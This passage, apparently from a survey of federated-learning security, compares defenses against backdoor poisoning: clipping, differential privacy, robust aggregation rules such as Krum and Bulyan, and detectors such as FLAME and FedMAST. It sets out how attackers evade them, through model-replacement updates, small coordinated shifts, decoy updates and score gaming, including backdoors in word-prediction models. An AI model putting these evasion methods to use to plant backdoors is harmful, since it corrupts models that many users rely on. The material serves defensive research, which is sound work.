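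| Defense | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping, bound 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Clipping, bound 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Clipping, bound 5, with weak noise | 16% | About 90% |
| Client-level differential privacy, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Client-level differential privacy, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than clipping or weak noise, but their results support this only against the looser clipping bound. Clipping at the tighter bound of 3 came within one percentage point of the best differentially private model's backdoor accuracy and kept about 12 points more main-task accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where the backdoor made the model classify red cars as cats, differential privacy at ε = 2.8 reduced backdoor accuracy to 8%, compared with 26% for clipping alone. But they report only one clipping bound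 for that dataset, and at ε = 6 differential privacy did worse than clipping, with 48% backdoor accuracy.

The formal guarantee also explains little of the protection in these tests. At ε = 3, it allows one client to multiply the probability of any outcome by 20. The low backdoor accuracy was measured against particular attacks, and a better attack could raise it without violating the guarantee. Backdoor accuracy was higher with more attackers. In a smaller digit test where all 100 clients took part in every round and ten were malicious, differential privacy at ε = 3 left backdoor accuracy at 20%, while main-task accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

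Losing accuracy matters more in word prediction, where accuracy is already low. Naseri and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model complete three sentences about London with the attacker's chosen words, such as one calling its people aggressive. Differential privacy at ε = 1.2 cut backdoor accuracy from around 80% to between 39% and 50%, but it also cut main-task accuracy by a fifth, from about 20% to 16%.

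Bagdasaryan and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with 1,000 participants per round. Their attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants. A clipping bound of 15 blocked five of their ten backdoor sentences because those needed larger updates, but others worked very well. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

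Xie and colleagues found that adding noise, which lowers ε, strengthens the guarantee only up to a point. After that, the model becomes so unsure of its predictions that fewer malicious clients are enough to change them. The problem is worse when clients have very different data, because the model is less accurate to begin with. They also note that Gboard and Siri already use differentially private federated learning. An operator who has already accepted less accuracy for the sake of privacy gets any protection against backdoors without any further loss of accuracy.

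In the client-level method, the server adds the noise, so a malicious client cannot opt out. In record-level differential privacy, which protects single examples instead of whole clients, each client clips and adds noise during its own training, so an attacker can skip both steps. Naseri and colleagues found that when attackers did this, backdoor accuracy rose above its level with no defense. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that attackers do better by skipping the noise, although adding it makes them harder to detect.

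Noise also harms some users more than others. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Wang and colleagues, enough noise suppressed the Southwest backdoor, but it lowered the model's accuracy more on correctly labeled Southwest planes than on ordinary images. A model learns rare honest examples in much the same way as an edge-case backdoor, from a few clients whose data look like nobody else's, so noise that hides the attacker's contribution also hides those honest clients' contributions.

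## Replacing the average with a robust rule

Clipping limits the length of each update, but the server still averages them. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a minority of bad updates should not be able to steer. The idea comes from distributed computing, where a "Byzantine" machine may send anything, through malice or malfunction.

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) consider a setting where, in every round, n clients each send the server a gradient, which measures how fast the error changes with each parameter. Up to f of the clients are malicious. They know the server's rule and every honest gradient, and they can collude. The honest gradients are noisy but correct on average, because all honest clients draw their examples from the same distribution.

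Averaging fails here against a single attacker. If the server gives client i a fixed weight λᵢ, an attacker who wants the result to be U sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the weighted sum comes out as exactly U. This is model replacement again, except that the attacker subtracts the honest updates instead of ignoring them. Changing the weights doesn't help unless the server happens to give the attacker a weight of zero.

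### What the theorems promise

Blanchard and colleagues call a rule F resilient if its output points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient g:

⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0

for some angle α below 90°. They also limit how widely the output may vary. Under these conditions training reaches a region where the gradient is small, whatever the malicious clients send. How small depends on the noise. For their own rule, Krum, with 4 malicious clients out of 20, the formula gives about 9.5 times the typical error in one honest client's gradient. Once the true gradient is smaller than that, the attackers can hide in the noise and bias the result. Larger batches of examples reduce the noise and shrink this region.

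A model can converge perfectly and still contain a backdoor. The theorems concern the average error on honest clients' data, which contain few or no inputs with the trigger. A backdoored model can have as low an average error as a clean one, so the attacker has no reason to prevent convergence. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) treats backdoors as a separate problem that its theory leaves open.

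Taking the median of each parameter on the server did not stop a backdoor in an experiment by Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), reported in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*. They trained a classifier on small images of clothing, with IID data and 10% malicious clients. Main-task accuracy was 92.8%, less than a percentage point below that of a model nobody had attacked, but the model classified every sandal with the trigger as a sneaker.

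### Rules that look for the middle

Krum, which takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, selects a single update and discards the rest. The server gives each update a score

s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

where j runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Vᵢ, and picks the update with the lowest score. Adding up the distances to all the other updates would be simpler, but two attackers could defeat that. One sends an extreme update that drags the center of the group far away, and the other sends an update at the new center, which then has the lowest score. Krum leaves the most distant updates out of each score, so this trick fails.

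Using one client's update per round wastes the work of all the others, so Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues picked these updates one at a time, rerunning Krum after each pick, but later versions take all m from a single ranking.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value that the clients sent for that parameter. The trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the other n − 2k, where k should be at least the number of malicious clients. A server that always outputs zero would resist every attack and learn nothing, so Yin and colleagues asked how much accuracy robustness has to cost. If each client holds N examples and a share δ of clients is malicious, the error of the trimmed mean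 is of the order

δ/√N + 1/√(nN)

ignoring logarithms and the number of parameters. For error functions with a single, well-defined minimum, no method does better. With 100 clients, 10,000 examples each and 10% malicious clients, both terms are 0.001, so the attackers roughly double the error. The median adds a term of 1/N, which only matters when clients hold little data.

The geometric median works on whole updates instead of single parameters. It is the point z with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the updates:

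minimize Σᵢ αᵢ ‖z − Vᵢ‖

Because the distances are not squared, a distant update pulls no harder than a nearby one. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses this rule in its method RFA. RFA finds the point by repeating a weighted average a few times, which takes about three times the usual communication. The server doesn't have to know how many clients are malicious, but the malicious clients must hold less than half of the total weight αᵢ. A single client can exceed that by lying about its number of examples. Client A's false report in the three-client example gave it 91% of the weight, so the geometric median would be exactly A's model.

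Distance is a weak test when a model has many parameters. Suppose honest updates vary with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each of a million parameters. Two of them are then roughly 1.4 apart, so an attacker can copy an honest update, change one parameter by 1 and be closer to the original than most honest clients are. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) argues that convergence is therefore not enough, and introduces a rule called Bulyan. The server first runs Krum or a similar rule repeatedly until it has selected n − 2f updates, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers to tolerate. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median, which removes a large change to a single parameter. Bulyan needs more honest clients per attacker than the other rules do.

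| Rule | Condition | Most malicious clients among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, original Multi-Krum ranking | n > 2f + 2 | 8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | n > 2f | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | f ≤ k < n/2 | 9 |
| Geometric median, equal weights | n > 2f | 9 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 4 |

These limits apply to the clients selected in each round, and a random selection will sometimes include too many malicious ones. If 10% of a large population is malicious and the server selects 20 clients per round, it will pick five or more malicious ones in about 4% of rounds, or about 22 rounds out of 500. Bulyan's condition fails in those rounds, even though attackers make up far less than a quarter of all clients.

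### The rules on five numbers

Suppose four honest clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for one parameter. Their mean is 0.4. The client that sent 0.9 has unusual data. A fifth client is malicious, so f, the number of malicious clients, is 1. The trimmed mean then drops the highest and lowest values. Krum scores each value by adding up its squared distances to the two nearest values, and Multi-Krum averages the four values with the lowest scores.

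| Rule | Attacker sends 10 | Attacker sends 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.32 | 0.35 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Krum | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The extreme value badly distorts the mean but hardly affects the other rules. When the attacker sends 0.15 instead, the mean is the most accurate rule in the table. Krum selects the attacker's value because its two neighbors, 0.1 and 0.2, give it the lowest score, 0.005. Multi-Krum discards the honest 0.9 and keeps the attacker's 0.15.

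The attacker causes only part of this. Even without the fifth client, the median would be 0.3, below the honest mean of 0.4. The attacker benefits from that gap and only has to add a value on the side where most values lie.

### Reversing parameters where clients disagree

Ozdayi and colleagues designed their defense, the robust learning rate, specifically against backdoors. They expect an attacker to push some parameters in a different direction from honest clients. The server counts, for each parameter, how many clients want to raise it and how many want to lower it. If the two counts differ by at least a threshold θ, the server applies the average as usual. Otherwise it applies the average with the opposite sign:

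ηⱼ = η if |Σᵢ sgn(Δᵢⱼ)| ≥ θ, and −η otherwise

Here Δᵢⱼ is client i's change to parameter j and η is the server's learning rate. With ten clients and θ = 4, the server moves the parameter with the average if the vote is eight to two, but against it if the vote is six to four. Moving against the average can remove an existing backdoor, while skipping the disputed parameters would leave it in place.

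In the clothing test, this defense reduced backdoor accuracy from 100% to 0% and left main-task accuracy at 92.9%. Because it also slowed training, Ozdayi and colleagues suggest that an operator could train normally and switch the defense on when the model is close to convergence.

The threshold θ is hard to choose because it has to exceed the number of malicious clients in a round, but a high threshold also reverses updates to parameters on which honest clients disagree. In Ozdayi and colleagues' test on handwritten digits split by writer, a round had about 33 clients, three of them malicious, and θ was 7. Suppose 19 of the 30 honest clients want to raise a parameter and 11 want to lower it. The difference is 8, so the server would raise the parameter, but three malicious votes against it reduce the difference to 5 and the server lowers it instead. Attackers can use this to slow or damage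 training. The attackers in these tests mostly just poisoned their data, though they also included one who reversed the training objective. An attacker who shapes an update to agree with the honest majority on most parameters would be a harder test.

### Using the server's own update as a reference

All the rules so far need an honest majority, because the server has nothing to compare the updates with except one another. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean dataset of its own, often fewer than 100 examples. In each round the server trains on these and gets its own update g₀. It then scores each client's update gᵢ by how closely its direction matches:

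TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

An update that points away from the server's gets a score of zero and drops out. The server rescales the others to the length of g₀, so scaling up an update achieves nothing, and averages them with the trust scores as weights:

g = Σᵢ TSᵢ (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

In one digit-recognition test, the model's error rate was 4% even with 60% malicious clients, the same as for FedAvg without an attack. Rules that rely on a majority of clients being honest could not achieve this.

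The adaptive attack behind this result tried to push the model in the opposite direction from normal training, as an attacker does to ruin overall accuracy. A backdoor attacker would rather follow the server's update and add a backdoor to it. Suppose a malicious update consists of the server's update plus a backdoor part of equal length at a right angle to it. Its trust score is still 0.71, and after rescaling, the backdoor part is 71% as long as g₀. An honest client with unusual data could easily score lower. FLTrust did resist the ordinary scaled backdoor updates that Cao and colleagues tested.

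The other objection is that the clean data may not exist. Pillutla and colleagues describe a federated server as one that contains no data, and BackFed gives its server none either. Collecting a hundred labeled digits is easy, but it is much harder to collect a hundred examples that represent the typing of a billion people. FLTrust works well only if the server's data are reasonably close to the overall distribution of the clients' data, which the server can't check directly. The assumption that such data exist seems much more reasonable for a group of hospitals that could agree on a small shared test set.

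### Small deviations that add up

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers could get past all the defenses that existed at the time by making small, coordinated changes to their updates, even without seeing honest clients' data. Attackers controlling 20% of clients cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%. The same method planted backdoors in digit-recognition and CIFAR-10 models without hurting their accuracy.

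In this attack, malicious clients estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter, and all send μ − zσ, where z is a small number. Suppose there are 20 honest clients and 5 malicious ones, and the honest values follow a normal distribution. About eight honest values will be more than 0.25σ below the mean. If the attackers all send μ − 0.25σ, their values will be the ninth to thirteenth lowest of the 25. The median is the thirteenth, so the attackers set it without sending an unusual value.

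A shift of 0.25σ does little in one round, but the attackers can repeat it in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can fully prevent this if it handles each round separately, without keeping track of which client sent what. For a share δ of malicious clients, there are training problems on which every such rule ends with an error of at least the order of

δσ² / μ

however long training continues. Here σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ measures how steeply the error rises around its minimum. The proof covers Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median.

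Their remedy has two parts, the first of which is momentum. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

mᵢ ← (1 − β) gᵢ + β mᵢ

Momentum with β = 0.9 averages updates over about ten rounds. This shrinks the noise in honest clients' updates to roughly a third, while a constant malicious shift keeps its size. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations therefore becomes one of about 0.8, which is easier to notice or suppress. Attackers can respond with a smaller shift, so momentum mainly slows them down rather than stopping them.

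The server then combines the averages by centered clipping. It starts from the previous round's result v and limits how far each client can pull away from it:

v ← v + (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − v‖)

Norm clipping limits an update's distance from zero. If honest clients have all been moving in the same direction for several rounds, centered clipping instead preserves that shared movement and limits only departures from it. Centered clipping also takes little computation, because the server doesn't have to compare clients with one another.

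In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, centered clipping almost always did best against four attacks on overall accuracy, three of which used 5 malicious clients out of 25. Their proof covers at most 10% malicious clients, and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000 that they did not try to reduce. The bound is therefore too loose for an operator to judge how safe a particular system is.

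Momentum also requires clients to take part in more than one round. A phone that joins only once has no earlier gradients to average, unlike a hospital that joins every round. The server must also recognize returning clients, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. Repeated small deviations are mostly a danger when the same few organizations train together, and momentum is practical in that setting.

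### When honest clients disagree

A client with unusual data also deviates in the same direction round after round, and momentum does not average that away. A follow-up paper, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), starts with an example that has no attackers. Some clients send −1 and slightly more send +1. The mean is close to 0, but Krum and both kinds of median return +1, which is badly wrong for nearly half the clients. In a digit-recognition test with non-IID data, where some digits were much rarer than others, averaging reached 98.8% accuracy. Krum reached 90%, the geometric median 83% and the coordinate-wise median 80%, because their models learned only the most common digits.

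An attacker can worsen such an imbalance just by copying an honest client. When 5 of 25 clients did this, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum but was 93% with plain averaging. The server could look for exact duplicates, but a little noise would disguise them, and the content of the updates is honest.

No aggregation rule can solve this in general. Suppose nine clients' data favor a parameter value of 0 and the tenth client's favor 1. If the tenth client is honest, the best shared value is 0.1. If it is malicious, the best value is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases and has to give the same answer, so it will be off by at least 0.05 in one of them. Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a lower bound. Let ζ² be the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. For any training algorithm, there are clients for which

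E‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ Ω(δζ²)

where w is the final model, f is the average error over honest clients, and Ω means "at least a constant times". A gradient of zero would mean that the model had reached an optimum. More rounds or more computation do not help, because the missing information is whether the unusual client is honest.

The bound can be avoided if one model can fit all clients' data at once, as very large neural networks often can. Honest clients' gradients then all approach zero near the same optimum, so they differ less as training goes on, and an attacker has less variation to hide in. Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence to an optimum in this case, provided there are not too many attackers. Their result is less reassuring for backdoors, because a model that can fit every client's data can probably also fit the attacker's examples.

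In bucketing, a practical remedy for variance among honest updates, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies a robust rule such as Krum to the averages. Differences between honest clients partly cancel in the averages, so the variance among honest inputs falls by a factor of s. But one malicious client can contaminate a whole group. With 4 attackers among 20 clients and s = 2, up to four of the ten groups may be contaminated, which raises the malicious share from 20% to as much as 40%. With s = 3, the attackers could contaminate a majority of the groups.

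Against the copying attack, using groups of two raised the geometric median's accuracy from 79% to 91%, close to the result for plain averaging. Krum's accuracy rose only from 37% to 53%. Centered clipping was already at 92% and gained about one percentage point.

These tests all used the MNIST digits. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defenses and found that around 30% used only this dataset, which they consider inherently robust, while 40% relied on simple attacks. Good results on MNIST may therefore be weak evidence of how these rules perform on harder tasks. Their re-evaluation used attacks on overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how the rules handle backdoors either.

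*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) criticizes bucketing because its results depend on how clients are randomly shuffled into groups. In some rounds, the shuffle groups clients whose updates are already similar, so averaging them barely reduces the differences between groups. Attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. The paper instead proposes nearest-neighbor mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its n − f closest updates before the server applies a robust rule. This method uses no randomness, so its guarantee holds in every round. In the paper's tests, it also estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing.

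More recent theory has tried to measure how much error each rule allows. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a robustness coefficient κ*, the worst possible value of

‖F − x̄‖² / ((1/(n − f)) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²)

where F is the rule's output, the xᵢ are the n − f honest updates and x̄ is their mean. The coefficient compares the squared error with the honest updates' own variance. For 20 clients with 4 attackers, their bounds put it between 1.3 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum when it averages 16 updates. This supports the common preference for Multi-Krum, although the ranges overlap and do not prove that it is better. Bareilles and colleagues present this as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a bound for a slightly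 modified version that tolerates any minority of attackers, using a different definition of robustness.

κ* is provably at least f/(n − 2f) for every possible rule. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, that lower bound is one third, so in the worst case the attackers can shift the result by at least 58% of the typical distance between an honest update and the honest mean. That distance grows as the honest clients' data differ more, which leaves more room for a backdoor.

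## Finding malicious updates by clustering and anomaly scores

Robust aggregation rules such as the median limit the effect of a bad update but don't identify the client that sent it. Detection methods try to identify malicious clients and exclude their updates, so that the server can average the rest as usual.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides these methods into three steps. The server first chooses what to measure about each update, such as all of its parameters or only those in the last layer. It then amplifies the difference between honest and malicious clients, for instance by comparing each client with all the others, a trusted reference or its own past updates. Finally, it decides whom to exclude, using a fixed threshold or a clustering algorithm. A mistake in one step is hard to repair in the next. For example, if FLTrust's reference update comes from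 unrepresentative data, no choice of threshold will correct the error.

### FLAME

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined clustering with clipping and noise. Their server first measures how much the directions of every two updates differ, using the cosine distance

dᵢⱼ = 1 − (Δᵢ · Δⱼ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δⱼ‖)

which is 0 if the updates point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Scaling up an update does not change this distance. However, the algorithm printed in the paper compares the clients' whole models. These all start from the same global model, and scaling an update does change the direction of the whole model, so the two versions can give different results.

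The server then runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together and labels the rest as outliers. FLAME requires a group to contain more than half of the clients, so there can be only one, and it discards the updates from clients outside that group. Older methods sorted clients into two groups and discarded the smaller. Attackers can defeat these methods by sending a few random decoy updates, which form the smaller group while the backdoored updates stay with the honest ones.

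Next, the server clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the round's updates, including the discarded ones in case the clustering removed many honest clients. After averaging, it adds noise with a standard deviation of λS to each parameter, where S is the median length. For images and word prediction, λ is 0.001, but across the CIFAR-10 model's 2.7 million parameters, the noise adds up to a random change about 1.6 times as long as the median update.

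Nguyen and colleagues combine clustering, clipping and noise because an attacker who evades one tends to be stopped by another. Training hard on the backdoor changes the update's direction, which clustering can detect. If the attacker instead scales up a less conspicuous update, clipping shrinks it. A short update that points in an ordinary direction gets past both, but its backdoor should be weak enough for a little noise to remove. In a test on detecting attacks in home-device traffic, with 40 malicious clients out of 100, removing the backdoor with noise alone took so much noise that main-task accuracy fell to 54%. After clustering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

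On CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced backdoor accuracy from 81.9% to 0% against constrain-and-scale and from 93.8% to 3.2% against the distributed backdoor attack. A simpler combination of two-group clustering, a fixed clipping bound and fixed noise left backdoor accuracy at 51.9%. Nguyen and colleagues state that FLAME lowered main-task accuracy by less than 0.4 points in all experiments, but their results for edge-case backdoors show a drop from 84.3% to 79.3%.

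The clustering seems to have contributed little on CIFAR-10. Only 23.8% of the clients it excluded were malicious, hardly more than the 20% expected from random exclusion. Clipping and noise must have provided most of the protection.

FLAME includes a theorem stating that adding enough noise makes a model free of backdoors, but the proof covers only linear models. Its noise settings also correspond to a differential privacy ε between 395 and 4,191, far too high to guarantee anything useful. The evidence that FLAME works therefore comes from its experiments.

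### One set of updates, two possible attackers

Suppose a model has two parameters and five clients send these updates:

| Client | Update | Cosine distance to nearest client |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0.005 |
| B | (10, 1) | 0.005 |
| C | (10, 3) | 0.004 |
| D | (10, 4) | 0.004 |
| E | (4, 20) | 0.454 |

Client E is malicious, and its backdoor requires a large change in the second parameter. The updates from A, B, C and D are all within 0.08 of one another and form the majority group, so the server discards E's update. E could divide its update by ten to make it look harmless, but the update's direction, and therefore its distance from each of the others, would stay the same.

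Suppose E is an honest client whose owner writes in a rare dialect, and D is an attacker who trained mostly on ordinary data, with just enough backdoor examples to raise the second parameter slightly. The server receives the same five updates, so it discards E and keeps D. Clipping barely shrinks D's update, because its length is 10.8 and the median is 10.4. Only the noise can still stop the backdoor, and D can send a similar update in the next round.

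### Other signs of a backdoor

FoolsGold penalizes clients that resemble one another, which FLAME would keep. It is based on the assumption that malicious clients, who share a goal, send updates that are more alike than those of honest clients, who train on different data. It finds each client's closest match and reduces the weight of clients whose match is too close. This cannot catch a lone attacker, because there is no second attacker to match. Attackers with different data can also send updates that are less alike than those of two honest clients with similar data.

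FoolsGold uses only the updates to the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each class. A client that trains on mislabeled images has to change these scores, so a backdoor should be more visible in this layer than in others. But an honest client with mostly cat pictures also changes the scores in an unusual way.

DeepSight also examines the last layer, and adds a test of how each model responds to random inputs. A model that has learned to favor the attacker's target class may do so even when the input is meaningless. According to *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), the server clusters the clients in three ways, combines the results into a new set of distances, and uses those distances to cluster the clients again. In *Venomancer* (2024), which tests an attack against DeepSight, the server needed 20,000 random inputs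 for each of three random seeds. The test requires running every client's model many times in every round, which comparing parameters does not.

In BackdoorIndicator, the server trains the global model on a test task before sending it to clients. The task is to assign a certain label to images unlike those the clients hold. Honest training tends to make the model forget this task, but training a backdoor with the same target label tends to preserve it, so a client is suspicious if its model still does well on the task. Chameleon relies on a similar effect, using images with the target label to help a backdoor last. An attacker who could work out which images the server used might train the model to forget them.

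FLDetector checks whether a client's updates change from round to round as honest training would predict. The predicted update is

Δ̂ᵢ,ₜ = Δᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + H (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

where H estimates how updates change as the global model moves. Suppose a client last sent +0.10 for some parameter, the global value has since risen by 0.2, and H is −0.3. The prediction is then 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. An update of 0.05 fits well, while 0.30 looks suspicious. The server estimates a single H for everyone from the global model's recent movements, so its predictions get worse when clients' data differ. It also needs several rounds of history, which leaves the first rounds undefended and makes the method a poor fit for phones that take part once.

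FreqFed applies the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, to express each update as a mixture of slow and fast waves. Tying a trigger to one output should shift an update's energy toward certain frequencies, so FreqFed compares the transformed updates pairwise and clusters them much as FLAME does. But the order of neurons within a layer is largely arbitrary, so it is hard to predict which frequencies a backdoor will affect. Ye and colleagues found that an uneven mix of classes can alter the frequencies more than a backdoor does.

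AlignIns examines the overall direction of an update and the signs of its individual changes. A backdoor might leave the direction almost unchanged but still give some changes the opposite sign from those in most clients' updates. Unlike the robust learning rate, which also uses signs, AlignIns excludes whole clients.

### Looking at single layers and combining signals

A server that compares whole updates can miss a backdoor that sits in a few layers among millions of ordinary changes. *FedSurrogate* therefore calculates the average cosine distance between clients for each layer, selects the five layers where this distance is largest, and clusters clients on those alone. A second check, based on evidence from several rounds, is meant to return honest clients to the average and catch attackers that the clustering missed. If a client remains under suspicion, the server replaces its five selected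 layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result a weight of 0.3.

The tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, who all took part in every round. The Dirichlet parameter was 0.5. These are the results on CIFAR-10 when every attacker used the full trigger:

| Defense | ASR | Main-task accuracy | Honest clients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 99.8% | 90.3% | – |
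| FoolsGold | 70.4% | 87.3% | 42.1% |
| AlignIns | 87.8% | 87.8% | 40.3% |
| FLAME | 1.9% | 83.2% | 31.9% |
| FedSurrogate | 1.6% | 87.9% | 9.1% |

With IID data, FoolsGold and AlignIns both kept ASR below 0.3% against the same attack. AlignIns also stopped the attack on CIFAR-100 with non-IID data, so its failure on CIFAR-10 would have been hard to predict.

In this test, FedSurrogate improves on FLAME mostly by keeping more honest clients and more accuracy. It kept ASR below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, but ASR rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%. The layers with the most disagreement may also be those where honest clients differ most, particularly when each has a different mix of classes. The paper's description of the second check is inconsistent. In the text, high scores are a sign of honesty, but the algorithm removes clients with high scores and rescues those with low ones.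 It is therefore safer to consult the published code when reimplementing the method.

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) argues that an attacker who hides one sign of a backdoor tends to leave another. Its defense, FedMAST, calculates 22 features of each update, including its length, its direction and the share of the change in the last layer. It uses these to calculate three main scores. The first compares the client with others in the round, and the second compares it with previously accepted updates. The third detects odd combinations of features, such as when an attacker keeps the model close to its usual position overall but concentrates the change in a late layer. FedMAST normally flags a client when at least two of the three scores are abnormal.

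A separate score tracks each client over time. It measures whether the changes within a layer are becoming more or less concentrated in a single pattern, and adds up small shifts in the same direction. Against an attack that aligns each layer of the malicious update with honest ones, this score flagged 89% of the malicious updates, while the other scores each flagged at most 1.8%. Without it, the attack success rate rose from 1.2% to 24.1%.

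FedMAST's main tests used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 per round, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, so the data were fairly evenly mixed. Over the last 100 of 200 rounds, ASR averaged 0.9% to 2.6% against six attacks, but FedMAST wrongly rejected 4% to 24% of honest updates. It also started with records from 50 attack-free rounds, which a new system would not have. When Subramanian and colleagues tested one attack without these records, FedMAST accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds and rejected all 98 that followed.

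Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, concentrate on the amplification step. Their server raises the size of each normalized change g to a power φ and keeps its sign:

g → sgn(g) |g|^φ, with φ = 1 + (φₘₐₓ − 1) e^(−kD)

With φ = 2, a change three times as large as another becomes nine times as large. D measures how unevenly the updates are spread around their average direction, and k sets how quickly φ falls as D grows. When the updates are similar, φ is high to expose a subtle attack. When they are scattered, φ falls toward 1 to avoid penalizing honest clients with unusual data. The server then averages a small core of clients closest to all the others and keeps a fixed number of clients near that average.

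Hu and colleagues simulated 200 clients, 20 of them per round, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.4. For edge-case backdoors on CIFAR-10, their results table lists an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.67% for their defense, compared with 5.12% for Scope, an earlier defense with a fixed φ. The paper's text lists 4.67% for the same test, which would make the improvement less than half a percentage point. In a separate comparison, adaptive scaling alone did worse than Scope (8.2% ASR against 6.0%), and only the combination with the core group did better. These results are weak evidence for adjusting φ.

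### When attackers know the score

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME against attackers who knew how it groups clients, with 80 malicious clients out of 200. Each malicious client poisoned a different share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that the updates filled the gap between the honest group and the more heavily poisoned ones. Clustering alone left backdoor accuracy at 100%, but the full defense reduced it to 0%. FLAME's noise does not stop every attack, however. Against the attack that aligns each layer, Subramanian and colleagues measured an ASR of 95% with FLAME and 100% with AlignIns.

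Attackers can evade other scores just as directly. They can add different random noise to each of their updates so that the updates are no longer similar enough for FoolsGold to penalize. In FAROS, a decoy update that points away from all the others would increase D, which lowers φ and makes the server less sensitive to the other malicious updates. Scores that build up over time depend on recognizing returning clients, so an attacker who can enroll new fake clients can start again with a clean record.

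Combining scores makes evasion harder, though the published tests don't show how much harder. *FedSurrogate* describes its attackers as knowing the defense fully, but they mainly make each layer of their updates resemble honest ones and do not optimize against the score that accumulates over rounds. Their attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 2.6%. Subramanian and colleagues built an attack that disguises the length, direction and layer pattern that FedMAST examines, and ASR stayed below 1%. Their attacker could not see the server's thresholds or stored history, and the paper leaves attacks on the drift score and changes of identity to future work.

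### When nobody is attacking

In many deployments, most rounds will include few or no malicious clients. If a server samples 1,000 phones per round and only one malicious phone appears every ten rounds, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of honest clients will discard about 1,000 honest updates for every malicious one it could catch.

Some defenses discard clients in every round, even when every client is honest. A method does this if it always splits clients into two groups and drops the smaller one. FAROS does it if the fixed number of clients it keeps is smaller than the number in the round.

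FLAME can in principle keep every client, but in the *FedSurrogate* tests it wrongly flagged 31% to 32% of honest clients, whatever the dataset or attack. This is roughly what would happen if it kept only the smallest group its rule allows. With 20 clients, four of them attackers, that group has 11 members, so the server would discard the attackers and five of the 16 honest clients. In a round without attackers, it would discard nine of 20 honest clients. This may do little harm when clients' data are similar. When Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME without attackers on traffic from six types of home device, dividing each type's data among several clients, training took an average of 1.67 extra rounds to come within 1% of the usual accuracy.

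Wrongful rejections are concentrated among a few honest clients. Across FedMAST's six main experiments, five clients accounted for 33% of wrongful rejections but only 6.5% of honest appearances. The server rejected their updates 69% of the time. In a test with more uneven data, the five worst-affected clients had a mix of classes much like everyone else's, so an operator could not have identified them from their class proportions alone. Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the scores for each client. That could help, but an attacker might then send odd, harmless updates for a while to make the server more tolerant before planting the backdoor.

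## Letting other clients test the model

Detectors such as FLAME compare the numbers inside updates because the server usually has no data on which to run the models. The clients have data, and it is more varied than what a server could easily collect. They can run a new model on their own examples and report whether it behaves oddly. This also makes evasion harder, because an attacker can try the test beforehand only on the malicious clients' data and has to guess how the model will behave on everyone else's.

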